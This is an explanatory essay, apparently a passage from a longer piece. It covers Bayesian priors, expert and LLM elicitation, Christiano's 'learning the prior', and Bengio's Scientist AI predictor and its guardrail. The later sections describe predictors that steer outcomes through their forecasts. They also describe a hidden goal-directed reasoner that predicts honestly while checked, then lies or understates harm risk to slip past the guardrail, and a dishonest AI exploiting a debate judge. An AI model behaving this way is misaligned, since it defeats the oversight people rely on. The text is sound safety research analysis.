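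Different doctors will also give different answers. In a procedure called SHELF, the experts discuss their reasons and agree on one set of judgements, and the analyst fits a single distribution to it. The analyst can instead combine separate distributions with a formula, but the result depends on the formula. Suppose one doctor's prior has a mean of 3 units and another's a mean of 5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging the two distributions gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.12. Multiplying them gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.35, so the combined prior is more confident than either doctor even though they disagree. Multiplying makes sense if their errors are independent, but doctors who learned from the same textbook may share errors.

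### Asking about outputs

An analyst can ask experts about a model's parameters or about the quantities it predicts. *elicito* (2025), which presents a software package for eliciting priors, calls these approaches structural and predictive elicitation. Questions about parameters work when the parameters mean something outside the model, as the mass of a star does. A neural network's weights have no such meaning, so a doctor couldn't estimate one, but could say what dose they would expect a particular child to need.

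To build a prior over functions, the analyst also has to learn how the doses at different ages depend on each other. For example, the analyst could ask how much the doctor would raise the estimate for a ten-year-old if the right dose for an eight-year-old turned out to be 1 unit higher than expected. If the doctor is equally unsure about both doses, an answer of 0.6 units implies a correlation of 0.6. With the squared-exponential kernel, that correlation gives a length scale of about two years, which the prior applies at every age.

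This saves many questions, but only because the kernel uses one length scale everywhere, an assumption the doctor never stated. Without such an assumption, the number of judgements needed grows quickly. A Gaussian prior over d quantities has d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances, which is 55 for ten quantities and 5,050 for a hundred. Mikkola and colleagues report that a well-known predictive method for linear regression can handle at least four inputs but could not be extended to hundreds, and that researchers had demonstrated a more flexible method, based on Gaussian processes, for only two parameters. Software can help by choosing the next question whose answer is expected to be most informative. Rules such as the maximum dose take much less effort to elicit, because an expert can state one with a single number and an age range.

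The accuracy of the resulting priors is hard to check because nobody can compare them directly with what the expert believes. Mikkola and colleagues found very few studies that compared several methods, all in specific applications. They also cite the view that most people can't express what they know as probabilities, even though people will give numbers if asked. As a safeguard, analysts can use Cooke's method, which includes questions whose answers they already know. The hospital could ask its doctors about past patients, check how often each doctor's ranges contained the right dose, and rely less on doctors whose ranges were too narrow.

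### Recovering priors from choices

Some experiments avoid asking people for probabilities. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, software proposes small changes to an object, such as a stick figure, and a participant accepts or rejects each change based on how well the result fits a category, such as "cat". After enough choices, how often a figure appears is about proportional to how likely the participant thinks a cat is to have that shape. Mikkola and colleagues suggest using similar methods as a standard for checking other elicitation methods.

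The hospital could do this with dosing curves. If a doctor finds curve A four times as plausible as curve B, and chooses A over B 80% of the time, the procedure will spend four times as long at A as at B. The doctor never has to state a number. But a doctor who always chose A would appear certain of it, so the method works only if people's choices vary in proportion to their beliefs.

Iterated learning makes a similar assumption. Each participant sees a few examples and infers the rule behind them, and that rule generates the examples for the next participant. The original examples gradually lose their influence, and the inferred rules come to reflect the participants' shared prior.

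Suppose every doctor starts with an 80% belief that children need low doses and a 20% belief that they need high ones. Each doctor sees one dose, which is low 90% of the time under the low rule and 30% of the time under the high rule, and then picks a rule at random with the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. The first dose comes from the high rule, and each later dose comes from the rule the previous doctor picked. The chance of picking the low rule is then 53% for the first doctor, 71% for the second and 77% for the third, and it approaches the 80% they started with. If the doctors always picked the more probable rule instead, the chance would settle at 75%. It would also settle there if they started at 60%, so the experiment would reveal little about their prior.

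As Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi describe in *AutoElicit* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths used iterated learning to recover language models' priors about causes, proportions and everyday quantities. The method assumes that a model follows Bayes' rule when it reads new examples. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models that answered without reasoning first did not update accurately in either test environment, so priors recovered through iterated learning may be unreliable.

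### Language models as experts

Capstick and colleagues instead ask the language model for a prior and update that prior with ordinary Bayesian software. For each input to a linear model, the language model estimates the mean and standard deviation of the coefficient, the number that multiplies that input. They word the request 100 different ways and combine the answers into one prior.

The main test was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia, using sensors in their homes. The data were private, so the language models could not have memorised them. With the elicited prior, the classifier needed about 15 labelled days to match the peak accuracy reached with a generic prior, which would have saved an estimated 220 days of collecting labels. This estimate is approximate because the training examples came from across the study, not from its first days. Eliciting a prior from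 GPT-4 Turbo cost $1.26 per dataset on average. Experts can also add what they know in plain language, for example that infected patients wake more often at night.

The stated confidence can be badly wrong. In one test, Capstick and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo only that the relationship was linear. The true coefficients were 2, −1 and 1, but the model estimated 0.5, −0.32 and 0.56, with standard deviations of about 0.12, 0.08 and 0.14. The first true value was more than 12 standard deviations from the estimate, and the prior gave worse predictions than a generic one. Telling the model one of the coefficients reduced the squared error about a hundredfold.

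A generic prior is easy to beat, though. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared elicited priors with the best of several standard methods, most of which use the data to decide how strongly to pull coefficients towards zero. One dataset contained New York house sales recorded in May and June 2026, after the language model was trained. The elicited prior reduced prediction error by 5.8% with 20 training sales and by 2.2% with 50, but had no advantage with 100. If the standard methods' error falls at a steady rate between 20 and 50 sales, then with 20 sales the prior reduced error about as much as ten more sales would have.

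On 18 other problems with 20 training examples each, the elicited prior clearly improved predictions on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It worsened them on four, by 8.8% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four problems with worse predictions used artificial data whose descriptions didn't match how the data were generated. These tests used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stronger one might do better.

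Many of the errors arose because the language models tended to give the effect of each input on its own, while a linear model needs the effect of each input with the others held fixed. Suppose the right dose depends only on weight, and rises by 1 unit for each standard deviation of weight. If age and weight have a correlation of 0.9, age on its own predicts a rise of 0.9 units for each standard deviation. A prior that includes both effects would add 1.9 units for a patient one standard deviation above average in both age and weight, almost twice the right amount.

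Asking again doesn't fix this. Zou and Liu found that errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and models from different companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Multiplying 20 equally confident answers together, as if they came from independent experts, would shrink the standard deviation by a factor of 4.5 but leave the shared error in place. Ensembles of reward models fail in the same way when all their members overrate the same responses.

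Models are also often overconfident on simpler questions. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models 400 questions about populations, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently improve this. The researchers then measured how far the intervals missed on questions with known answers, and widened the intervals for the remaining questions accordingly. This brought coverage close to 95% for most models. The hospital could correct a model's intervals for adults this way, but the correction might not hold for children, because the method requires the new questions to resemble the old ones.

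Zou and Liu recommend keeping the language model's central estimate and letting the data determine how much to trust it. They also tested a mixture of the elicited prior and a generic one, which gives more weight to whichever predicts the data better. In 40 further comparisons, the mixture's error was at most 7.5% above that of the best choice. A rule that trusted the elicited prior either completely or not at all was up to 13.9% worse.

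The same idea can extend to the form of the model. In *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a language model turns a plain description of a problem into many formal models, and the software takes a weighted average of their predictions. But if a language model's guesses about adults fit the adult records well, the software would also rely on its untested guesses about children. Zou and Liu also warn that their checks would accept a biased prior if the data had the same bias.

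### Learning the prior

Experts can't state a prior for every pattern in a large dataset, and they can't read billions of examples to see which patterns hold. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a method for such cases called learning the prior, or imitative generalisation. He worried that the prior built into neural networks might be dangerous as well as inaccurate. In his method, people judge which assumptions are plausible and what follows from them, while software searches for the assumptions that best explain the data.

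Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains it with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs, every husky is on snow. In the new ones, some are on grass. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky", which people would find absurd. The method works as follows:

1. Software proposes a text, z, that explains how to recognise each breed.
2. People judge how plausible z is.
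3. People also judge how probable each photograph's label is, assuming that z is true.
4. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, since there are too many texts and photographs for people to judge them all.
5. The software searches for the text z\* that maximises log p(z) + Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z), where xᵢ is a photograph and yᵢ its label.
6. People use z\* to label a random sample of the new photographs, and another network learns to label the rest in the same way.

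The formula gives the MAP estimate, and people supply both the prior and the likelihood. The final network doesn't have to infer that a husky can stand on grass, because people used z\* to label examples like that.

Suppose the software compares two texts. One describes huskies as fluffy dogs that look like wolves, and the other describes them as dogs on snow. People find the wolf text 10,000 times more plausible. But snow is easy to recognise, so they give each correct label a probability of 0.97 when using the snow text and 0.95 when using the wolf text. The table shows the total score for each text, and the text with the higher total wins.

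| | Wolf text | Snow text |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior, relative to the wolf text | 0 | −9.2 |
| Log-likelihood of 100 photographs | −5.1 | −3.0 |
| Total with 100 photographs | −5.1 | −12.3 |
| Total with 1,000 photographs | −51.3 | −39.7 |

With 1,000 photographs, the absurd text wins because people make fewer mistakes when they apply it. A longer text could prevent this by stating that huskies look like wolves and that the labelled photographs happen to show them in winter. People could then use the snow as a clue in the labelled photographs and ignore it in the new ones.

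People can't report a log prior directly, so Barnes suggests asking which of two texts is more plausible. If 90% of people choose one text, then under a simple model of their choices, it is nine times as plausible as the other. This works poorly for extreme ratios. If 100 people all choose the wolf text, the true ratio could plausibly be anything above about 33 to 1. If the software used 33 to 1, the snow text would win after about 170 photographs instead of about 440.

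For the hospital, z could be a set of dosing guidelines. Adult records can't show whether the guidelines need a maximum dose for children, so people would choose the version they judge more plausible. Doctors could then use the chosen guidelines to recommend doses for a sample of children.

### When the assumptions are too large to judge

Barnes describes the method as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Searching through long texts is difficult, and some knowledge is hard to put into words. For example, a blind person working from text alone would need instructions for calculating every edge in a photograph from its pixels. Barnes therefore considers making z a neural network with notes on what each part detects. But the notes could mislabel a snow detector as a husky detector. The network would do just as well on the old photographs, and people would have to notice that it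 never used the dog's ears or tail.

A useful z might also contain far more statements than anyone could judge together. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains why judging them separately isn't enough. If z contains 1,000 statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004% if they are independent, but 99% if they are either all true or all false. The log prior could therefore be wrong by up to 10, which is more than the wolf text's advantage in the table.

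People might hope to manage this by assuming that each statement depends on only a few others. Geoffrey Irving argued in 2022 that this may fail if a generative network supplies the statements. Such a network often represents sentences as points in a continuous space. Small steps from a sentence about huskies looking like wolves might produce dozens of slight variations, until the sentences are about ripe tomatoes. Each sentence is strongly related to its neighbours but not to distant sentences, and there is no clear place to divide them into independent groups. Earlier experiments with such a network even produced "i can't do it" next to "i can do it", and if z contained both, its probability would be zero.

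Checking statements in pairs doesn't solve the problem either. When a fair four-sided die is rolled, the statements "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" each have probability 1/2. Each pair is true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the last statement is "it is 2 or 3" instead, the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true together. Someone who had checked every pair therefore couldn't tell a plausible z from an impossible one. If two AIs debated the plausibility of z in front of a human judge, a dishonest one could exploit this.

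In a reply to the *Notes*, Irving agreed that the basic problem is hard to avoid and saw two possible solutions. Probabilities built from small groups of statements might be accurate enough, with a safety margin for what they miss. Otherwise, researchers would need a way to make a model act only on knowledge that people can understand.

Even the best z may be unreadable. Christiano first imagined z as an enormous body of text that a network would store in compressed form. He later thought it would have to resemble the structure of an ordinarily trained network, and Irving expected it to end up as a network's weights. People would then need tools for interpreting neural networks before they could judge z, and the *Notes* suggests that the proposal might reduce to that existing problem of interpretation.

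### Comparing the work with rewards and preference labels

Rewards also depend on human judgement, because developers either write a reward by hand or train a reward model on people's choices between answers. The table compares what people must do for each method.

| Method | What people do | How often | How an error appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward | A designer writes a formula for scoring behaviour | Once, then after each failure someone notices | The score rises while behaviour gets worse |
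| Preference labels | Labellers choose the better of two answers | Usually thousands of times, and again when the model's answers change | The model produces more of whatever labellers or the reward model overrate |
| Prior over outputs | Experts give ranges for chosen cases and check the results | Dozens of times, mostly before training | Predictions are wrong or too confident where data are scarce |
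| Rule | An expert states a limit and where it applies | Once, then at each review | The wrong limit applies to everyone it covers |
| Prior from a language model | A designer describes the task and its inputs | Once per task | Repeated answers agree on the same mistake |
| Learning the prior | People compare texts and use them to label cases | Throughout the search and again for new cases | A bad assumption goes unnoticed in a large z |

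Expert priors need far fewer answers than preference labels, but each answer matters more. If 5% of preference labels are wrong at random, the errors largely cancel out. If a doctor misplaces the decimal point in M by one place, every child's limit is wrong by a factor of ten. A second doctor could catch that mistake by reading one number, though, whereas someone would have to compare many answers to notice that labellers prefer long ones.

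The methods also differ in when errors become visible. Optimising a reward tends to expose its faults during training, if anyone inspects the behaviour as well as the score. A fault in the prior for children has no effect on adults, so the hospital could use the software for years before treating a child revealed it. The analyst can look for such faults by showing doctors what the prior recommends for unusual patients, such as premature babies, before the software treats any.

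## Predictors trained towards a Bayesian posterior instead of a reward

The radio-controlled car had a good prior on its own movement but still needed a reward to make it park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won a Turing Award in 2018, wants to build an AI whose core is never trained on a reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe this design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is developing it.

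Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the fullest account. They want to avoid "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They argue that a model can acquire it by imitating people, who have goals, or by training on rewards for the effects of its answers. Their alternative is a predictor Q that takes a statement y and some context x, and returns the probability that y is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior given a prior P₀ and a dataset Dₙ:

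Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The prior covers causal models, which describe how the truth of each statement depends on others. It gives more probability to models with shorter descriptions. Like other priors on predictors, it describes the world rather than the designer's intent, which enters later through a definition of harm.

### Separating facts from claims

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns people's lies and mistakes along with facts. Bengio and colleagues would first rewrite the training text to separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs would count as facts. Almost everything else would become a record that someone made a claim, with the source and date attached. For example, if a website stated that the Earth is flat, the record would show only that the website published that claim.

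The predictor must then explain these records. For each claim someone makes, the explanation must include the claim's truth as an unobserved variable with its own probability. A second model, the Explainer, generates other unobserved facts that might help explain the records, such as the speaker's motives, and the predictor estimates how likely they are.

Suppose ten web pages state the same dosing rule, and each page is three times as likely to state it if it is true as if it is false. If the pages are independent, together they favor the rule by 3¹⁰ to one, or about 59,000 to one. If nine copied the tenth, they favor it by only three to one. A predictor that explains why each page exists can allow for copying, while a model that only imitates the pages learns to repeat the rule. Similarly, the hospital's overdose records would be direct evidence of what its doctors did, but only indirect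 evidence of the right dose.

This works only if factual statements keep their meaning in subjects with few confirmed facts. A model might learn that "X is true" means X in mathematics, but "experts would say X" in psychology. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the factual meaning because one fact can explain many records at once, and they suggest checking this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. So far, they have specified what the rewriting must achieve but not an algorithm for it. They also accept that a network might have knowledge it can't express as statements, and that asking it questions would not reveal this knowledge.

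### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor can influence what it predicts. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of low glucose overnight if nobody intervenes, and nurses respond to a published forecast q by reducing the chance to 0.4 × (1 − q). Publishing a forecast of 40% would lower the chance to 24% and make the forecast wrong, whereas a forecast of about 29% would still be right after the nurses responded. Some questions have several answers that would be right once published. For example, a trusted election forecast might come true whichever candidate it favoured. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could then learn to choose the answers that make the world easier to predict.

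Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which the training objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep do not depend on what would happen if people used the predictor's answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast those consequences, and any that people later observe can go into the dataset for a future training run as ordinary records. This rule is easy to break by accident. For example, if LawZero trained ten predictors and kept the one that hospitals liked best, the hospitals' reactions would act as a reward.

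The formal definition uses symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let ν give the probability of each training update. Training is consequence-invariant if

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

where Qₜ is the predictor after t steps. In other words, training treats two predictors alike if they differ only in how such a relabelling names the future.

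In one of the paper's examples, a point moves left or right one step at a time, and the published forecast sets the probability of each move, between 25% and 75%. A predictor could steer the point towards +5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a move right when the point is below 5 and a 25% chance when it is above. Every forecast would be accurate. But if the predictor's forecasts must be symmetric between left and right, forecasting 75% right at +3 requires forecasting 75% left at −3. That would push the point away from +5, so the predictor can't steer towards +5 from every position.

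It could still steer towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in the same place. The protection depends on how many symmetries the real situation has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. The exact posterior has all of these symmetries, but a partly trained predictor may not, which is why the requirement applies to the training process. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is hard to check by observing a model's behaviour.

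### A guardrail that uses the same predictor

Separate software, called the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. People define a harmful event H in ordinary language, and the scaffold asks the predictor how much releasing the answer would raise its probability compared with saying nothing:

increase = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | no release)

Here logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and the scaffold treats a negative result as zero. The scaffold withholds the answer if the increase is at least α, a threshold that people choose. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets no prediction.

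Suppose the hospital sets α = 1, which allows an answer to multiply the odds of harm by up to 2.7. If a child has a 0.1% chance of severe harm without the software's answer and a 2% chance with it, the odds rise about twentyfold (3.0 on the logarithmic scale used for α), so the scaffold withholds the answer. But ten answers that each double the odds would all pass, and together they could raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 51%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and leave the rule for limiting the total increase to future work. They also assume that saying nothing is the cautious choice, which may be false for a child who needs insulin.

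The definition of harm is the part of the system that expresses what people want. Bengio and colleagues note that a definition that withstood strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They hope a looser definition will be enough, because the predictor can consider several interpretations and report a higher risk if any plausible one implies serious harm. The predictor would still miss a harm that no interpretation covers.

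### The safety bound

A predictor only approximates the posterior, and some approximations could be dangerous. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it over the whole deployment, even with its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

Bengio and colleagues group predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors that are about equally far from the posterior according to the training objective. They define two quantities:

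- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- C_bad is the most that training can multiply this share within a band.

The theorem states that at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Before training, the dangerous share of any band is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell in every band, so the average over the bands is too, which proves the theorem. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is also a billion, the bound is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

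The only difficulty is therefore showing that the two quantities are small. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. For this harm to occur, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

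The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and errors in neural networks often have a common cause. Suppose one predictor in a million, among those with similar loss, has learned to underestimate every kind of slow psychological harm. That one fault would cause all 10,000 errors, so R_shell would be at least one in a million no matter how many messages the plan needed. A related concession in the paper's appendix is that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

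The argument about C_bad is that no training signal points towards harm, so the dangerous share could increase only through an accidental correlation, for example if dangerous predictors happened to have unusually small gradients. The appendix suggests testing whether gradients and similar quantities can identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors among models with equal loss. If they can, C_bad may be large.

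In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by extraordinary luck. The theorem needs a stronger condition. An ordinary random network is harmless because it is incompetent, but R_shell also covers the rare random networks that happen to predict as well as a trained one. Those networks can't be assumed harmless on the same grounds, and they are far too rare to find by drawing random weights.

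### What the bound assumes

Formally, the theorem requires only that C_bad is finite and that training never reaches predictors with zero probability at the start. The other assumptions make the bound small or connect it to real safety.

| Assumption | What it requires | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Honest target | Only the exact posterior minimises the training objective | Design requirement |
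| No signal from consequences | Training ignores the effects of using the answers | Design requirement, hard to verify |
| Rare dangerous predictors | R_shell is very small | Informal argument, not proved for any specific harm |
| Limited concentration | C_bad is not too large | Informal argument and a proposed test |
| Attention to harm | Training gives enough weight to the questions the guardrail asks | Design requirement |
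| Adequate posterior | The exact posterior, with its guardrail, stays within the risk limit | Assumed, needs checking for each use |
| Neutral prior and data | Nobody chose them to steer the system towards harm | Assumed |
| Audited scaffold | Explicit rules govern every choice outside the predictor | Design requirement |

The case for accuracy also assumes that the possible causal models include a correct one, that the data are informative enough to identify it, that the same causal mechanisms apply in the past and the future, and that statements keep their intended meaning.

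Even if every assumption holds, the theorem measures harm by the posterior's estimate rather than by actual outcomes. Suppose the hospital's data contain so little about premature babies that the posterior puts the risk of a certain dose at 1 in 1,000, when the true risk is 1 in 10. A predictor that matched the posterior exactly could recommend this dose and still not count as dangerous. More computation brings the predictor closer to the posterior without making the posterior more accurate. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

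They also exclude uncoordinated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious questions, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, likewise describes a formal case that rests on assumptions. But it claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is true only if greater accuracy means matching a posterior that is safe.

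### Could a broad prior favour a hidden reasoner?

Paul Christiano gave a reason to doubt that such a posterior is safe. His argument concerns universal priors, which give some probability to every computable hypothesis. One such prior is defined by choosing a computer program at random and using it to predict the data. If P is universal and Q is any other computable prior, there is a constant c above zero such that P(x) > c × Q(x) for all data x. P therefore predicts almost as well as Q given enough data, though it may need a great deal if c is tiny.

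A universal prior can also contain a better prior as one of its hypotheses. Suppose a programming language requires the user to type every character ten times. A theory that takes 1,000 characters in a normal language takes 10,000 in this one. But a program could first define the normal language, at a cost of perhaps 1,000 characters, and then state the theory in 1,000 more. The indirect version is much shorter, so it gets much more probability. This is harmless, since a language has no goals. Christiano's concern is that the best indirect explanation may be a reasoner that does have them:

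1. A random program is a poor prior for our world, so describing the world directly takes many bits.
2. An intelligent reasoner could work out a better prior. It might, for example, consider only worlds in which reasoners exist and their choices matter.
3. If describing the reasoner takes fewer bits than its better prior saves, the explanation that includes the reasoner becomes more probable than the direct one.
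4. The simplest such reasoners are goal-directed, and predict well because good predictions serve their goals.
5. Many different goals would lead a reasoner to predict well while people check its predictions. Once they can't check, some of those goals would favour false predictions.

Suppose the direct description takes 10,000 bits, the reasoner takes 2,000, and the world takes another 7,000 under the reasoner's prior. The indirect explanation then takes 9,000 bits, which is 1,000 fewer than the direct one, so it starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable. The data so far don't change these odds, because both explanations fit all of it. The posterior would therefore match the reasoner's predictions even in cases that nobody has checked.

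Christiano thought the same argument applied to neural networks, though he was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice. He also worried about a milder failure, that reasoners that predict well on simple questions might generalise badly to the harder ones people care about. The third and fourth premises seem the least certain. Nobody has measured how many bits a reasoner takes or saves, and the language example shows that a hypothesis can supply a better prior without having goals.

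### How far the bound answers this argument

The 2026 paper deals with one version of the problem, in which the exact posterior is sound but training produces a network with a goal-directed reasoner in its weights. To cause harm, that reasoner would have to give many coordinated answers that depart from the posterior, so it would count as a dangerous predictor and the theorem would apply. But Christiano's argument is also a reason to doubt that R_shell is small. Random networks are biased towards simple functions, so if goal-directed reasoners are among the simplest good predictors, they could make up a large share of the random networks with low loss. The bound does not rule this out, because it is useful only if such networks are rare.

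The other version is worse because the reasoner dominates the exact posterior, so training towards the posterior would produce the failure. The theorem excludes this case by assuming an adequate posterior. Bengio and colleagues reply informally that a broad prior should give little weight to mechanisms that could sustain a complicated harmful plan. They add that a posterior can include models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If such a model became dominant, they argue, people could discover it by asking for explanations, and it would raise the predicted risk of harm.

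These replies work well for a hypothesis that describes a malicious agent somewhere in the world. But in Christiano's case, the reasoner produces the hypothesis's predictions, including its estimate of the risk of harm. It could put the risk at 0.1% when the true risk is 50%, and the guardrail would release the answer. Giving the hypothesis a small share of the prior doesn't prevent this, because the data may rule out nearly everything else. Requiring the future to follow the same mechanisms as the past doesn't help either, because a single unchanging mechanism can behave differently when nobody can check it.

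*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, by Bengio, describes a further safeguard in an earlier version of the design. It would reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts serious harm, which it tests by checking whether the joint probability of the hypothesis and the harm exceeds a threshold. Suppose a deceptive explanation has 99% of the posterior and an honest one has 1%, and the probability of harm under the honest one is 50%. The joint probability is 0.5%, so a threshold of 0.1% would stop the action. But if the deceptive explanation is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable, no practical threshold would help. Bengio identified missing hypotheses as the most serious danger for this design, since a network that gives the correct explanation almost no probability will rarely sample it, and the mistake may never be found.

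### Better priors and safer hypotheses

Christiano's preferred reply was to give the system a prior so good that no reasoner inside it could do better. He called such a prior competitive, and learning the prior was his attempt to build one. The prior doesn't have to be perfect. In the example, one that described the world directly in 8,500 bits would beat the reasoner's 9,000 and make the direct explanation 2⁵⁰⁰ times as probable.

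Scientist AI may already have some of this advantage. Its hypotheses use natural language, mathematics and code, and Bengio's earlier article points out that a known scientific theory would need only a short reference to where people had written it down. This makes human explanations much shorter than they would be in a random program. But descriptions of an intelligent reasoner might also become shorter, because people have written a great deal about minds, so the overall effect is unclear.

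Another approach is to restrict the prior to hypotheses that can't contain a hidden reasoner. Such a prior might cover only epistemic states, which record how probable a person finds each statement. It would favour states that are limited in size, fairly coherent and slow to change. The person could narrow down the possible states by making claims, and the system would infer what else they believe. The system would not need an exact model of the person, as long as some hypothesis led it to defer to the actual person.

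The mathematics for this is still a sketch. Someone with perfectly coherent beliefs would be certain of every mathematical truth, which no person is, so the prior has to allow some incoherence. It might include rules for how people draw conclusions, but a prior over all possible rules starts to resemble a prior over programs, which could reintroduce the reasoner. It is also unclear how badly the method would fail if the person made a basic mistake when stating their beliefs.

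A designer could instead keep the broad prior and let the system take an action only if it is safe under every hypothesis. Like worst-case planning over rewards, this could leave the system doing nothing.

### Experiments, cost and timing

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, but it proposes challenging the bound by training many models and searching for dangerous ones within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. The search could not prove the claim even if it found none, because it might have missed them.

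In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described two planned experiments. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune a larger pretrained model with the new objective and the rewritten data. LawZero had already found that the benchmark scores of most open-weight models fall after a little fine-tuning on anything, which makes ability harder to measure. Bengio suspects that these models had overfitted the benchmarks.

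Wiblin, the interviewer, says critics object that the method may be less sound in practice than in theory, and that it may arrive too late because the leading models are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match. Bengio expects training costs to be similar to those of ordinary models, since only the objective and the way the data is presented change. But a company that wanted an equally capable predictor to monitor its existing model would need roughly twice the computing power.

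LawZero can't pay for training on that scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's launch funding at $40 million. Bengio said it had about $35 million from philanthropy, and he expected government support to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions, which companies, governments or donors would have to provide. Bengio hopes small demonstrations over the next year or two will persuade them. He thinks the main obstacle at the leading companies is a lack of attention, because they are competing too hard to try a different method.

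Wiblin also asked whether a predictor that doesn't act could compete with systems that run experiments and learn from the results. Bengio replied that it could learn from records of other agents' actions, and that software could use its probabilities to choose the most informative experiments. He also expects explicit causal reasoning to make it more capable than current models in unfamiliar situations. Wiblin was sceptical because, if that were true, companies would already have a strong commercial reason to invest in the method.

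Most customers want agents, and Bengio now plans to build one by using the predictor to estimate which actions are likely to achieve a user's goal without causing harm. This brings back part of the problem with rewards, because a search for the best action can also find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly allows. If a policy's search includes 1,000 harmful actions and the guardrail independently misses one in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Bengio proposes to train the policy and the guardrail together, as one network, and to avoid optimising the policy where the guardrail is uncertain. The published theorem does not cover such an agent.

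The guarantee also doesn't cover the fine-tuned version, because it requires training from scratch. LawZero plans to start with a predictor that companies can add to their existing monitors. Bengio expects this first system to violate some of the theorem's conditions, but he thinks it will probably still be safe enough for monitoring.
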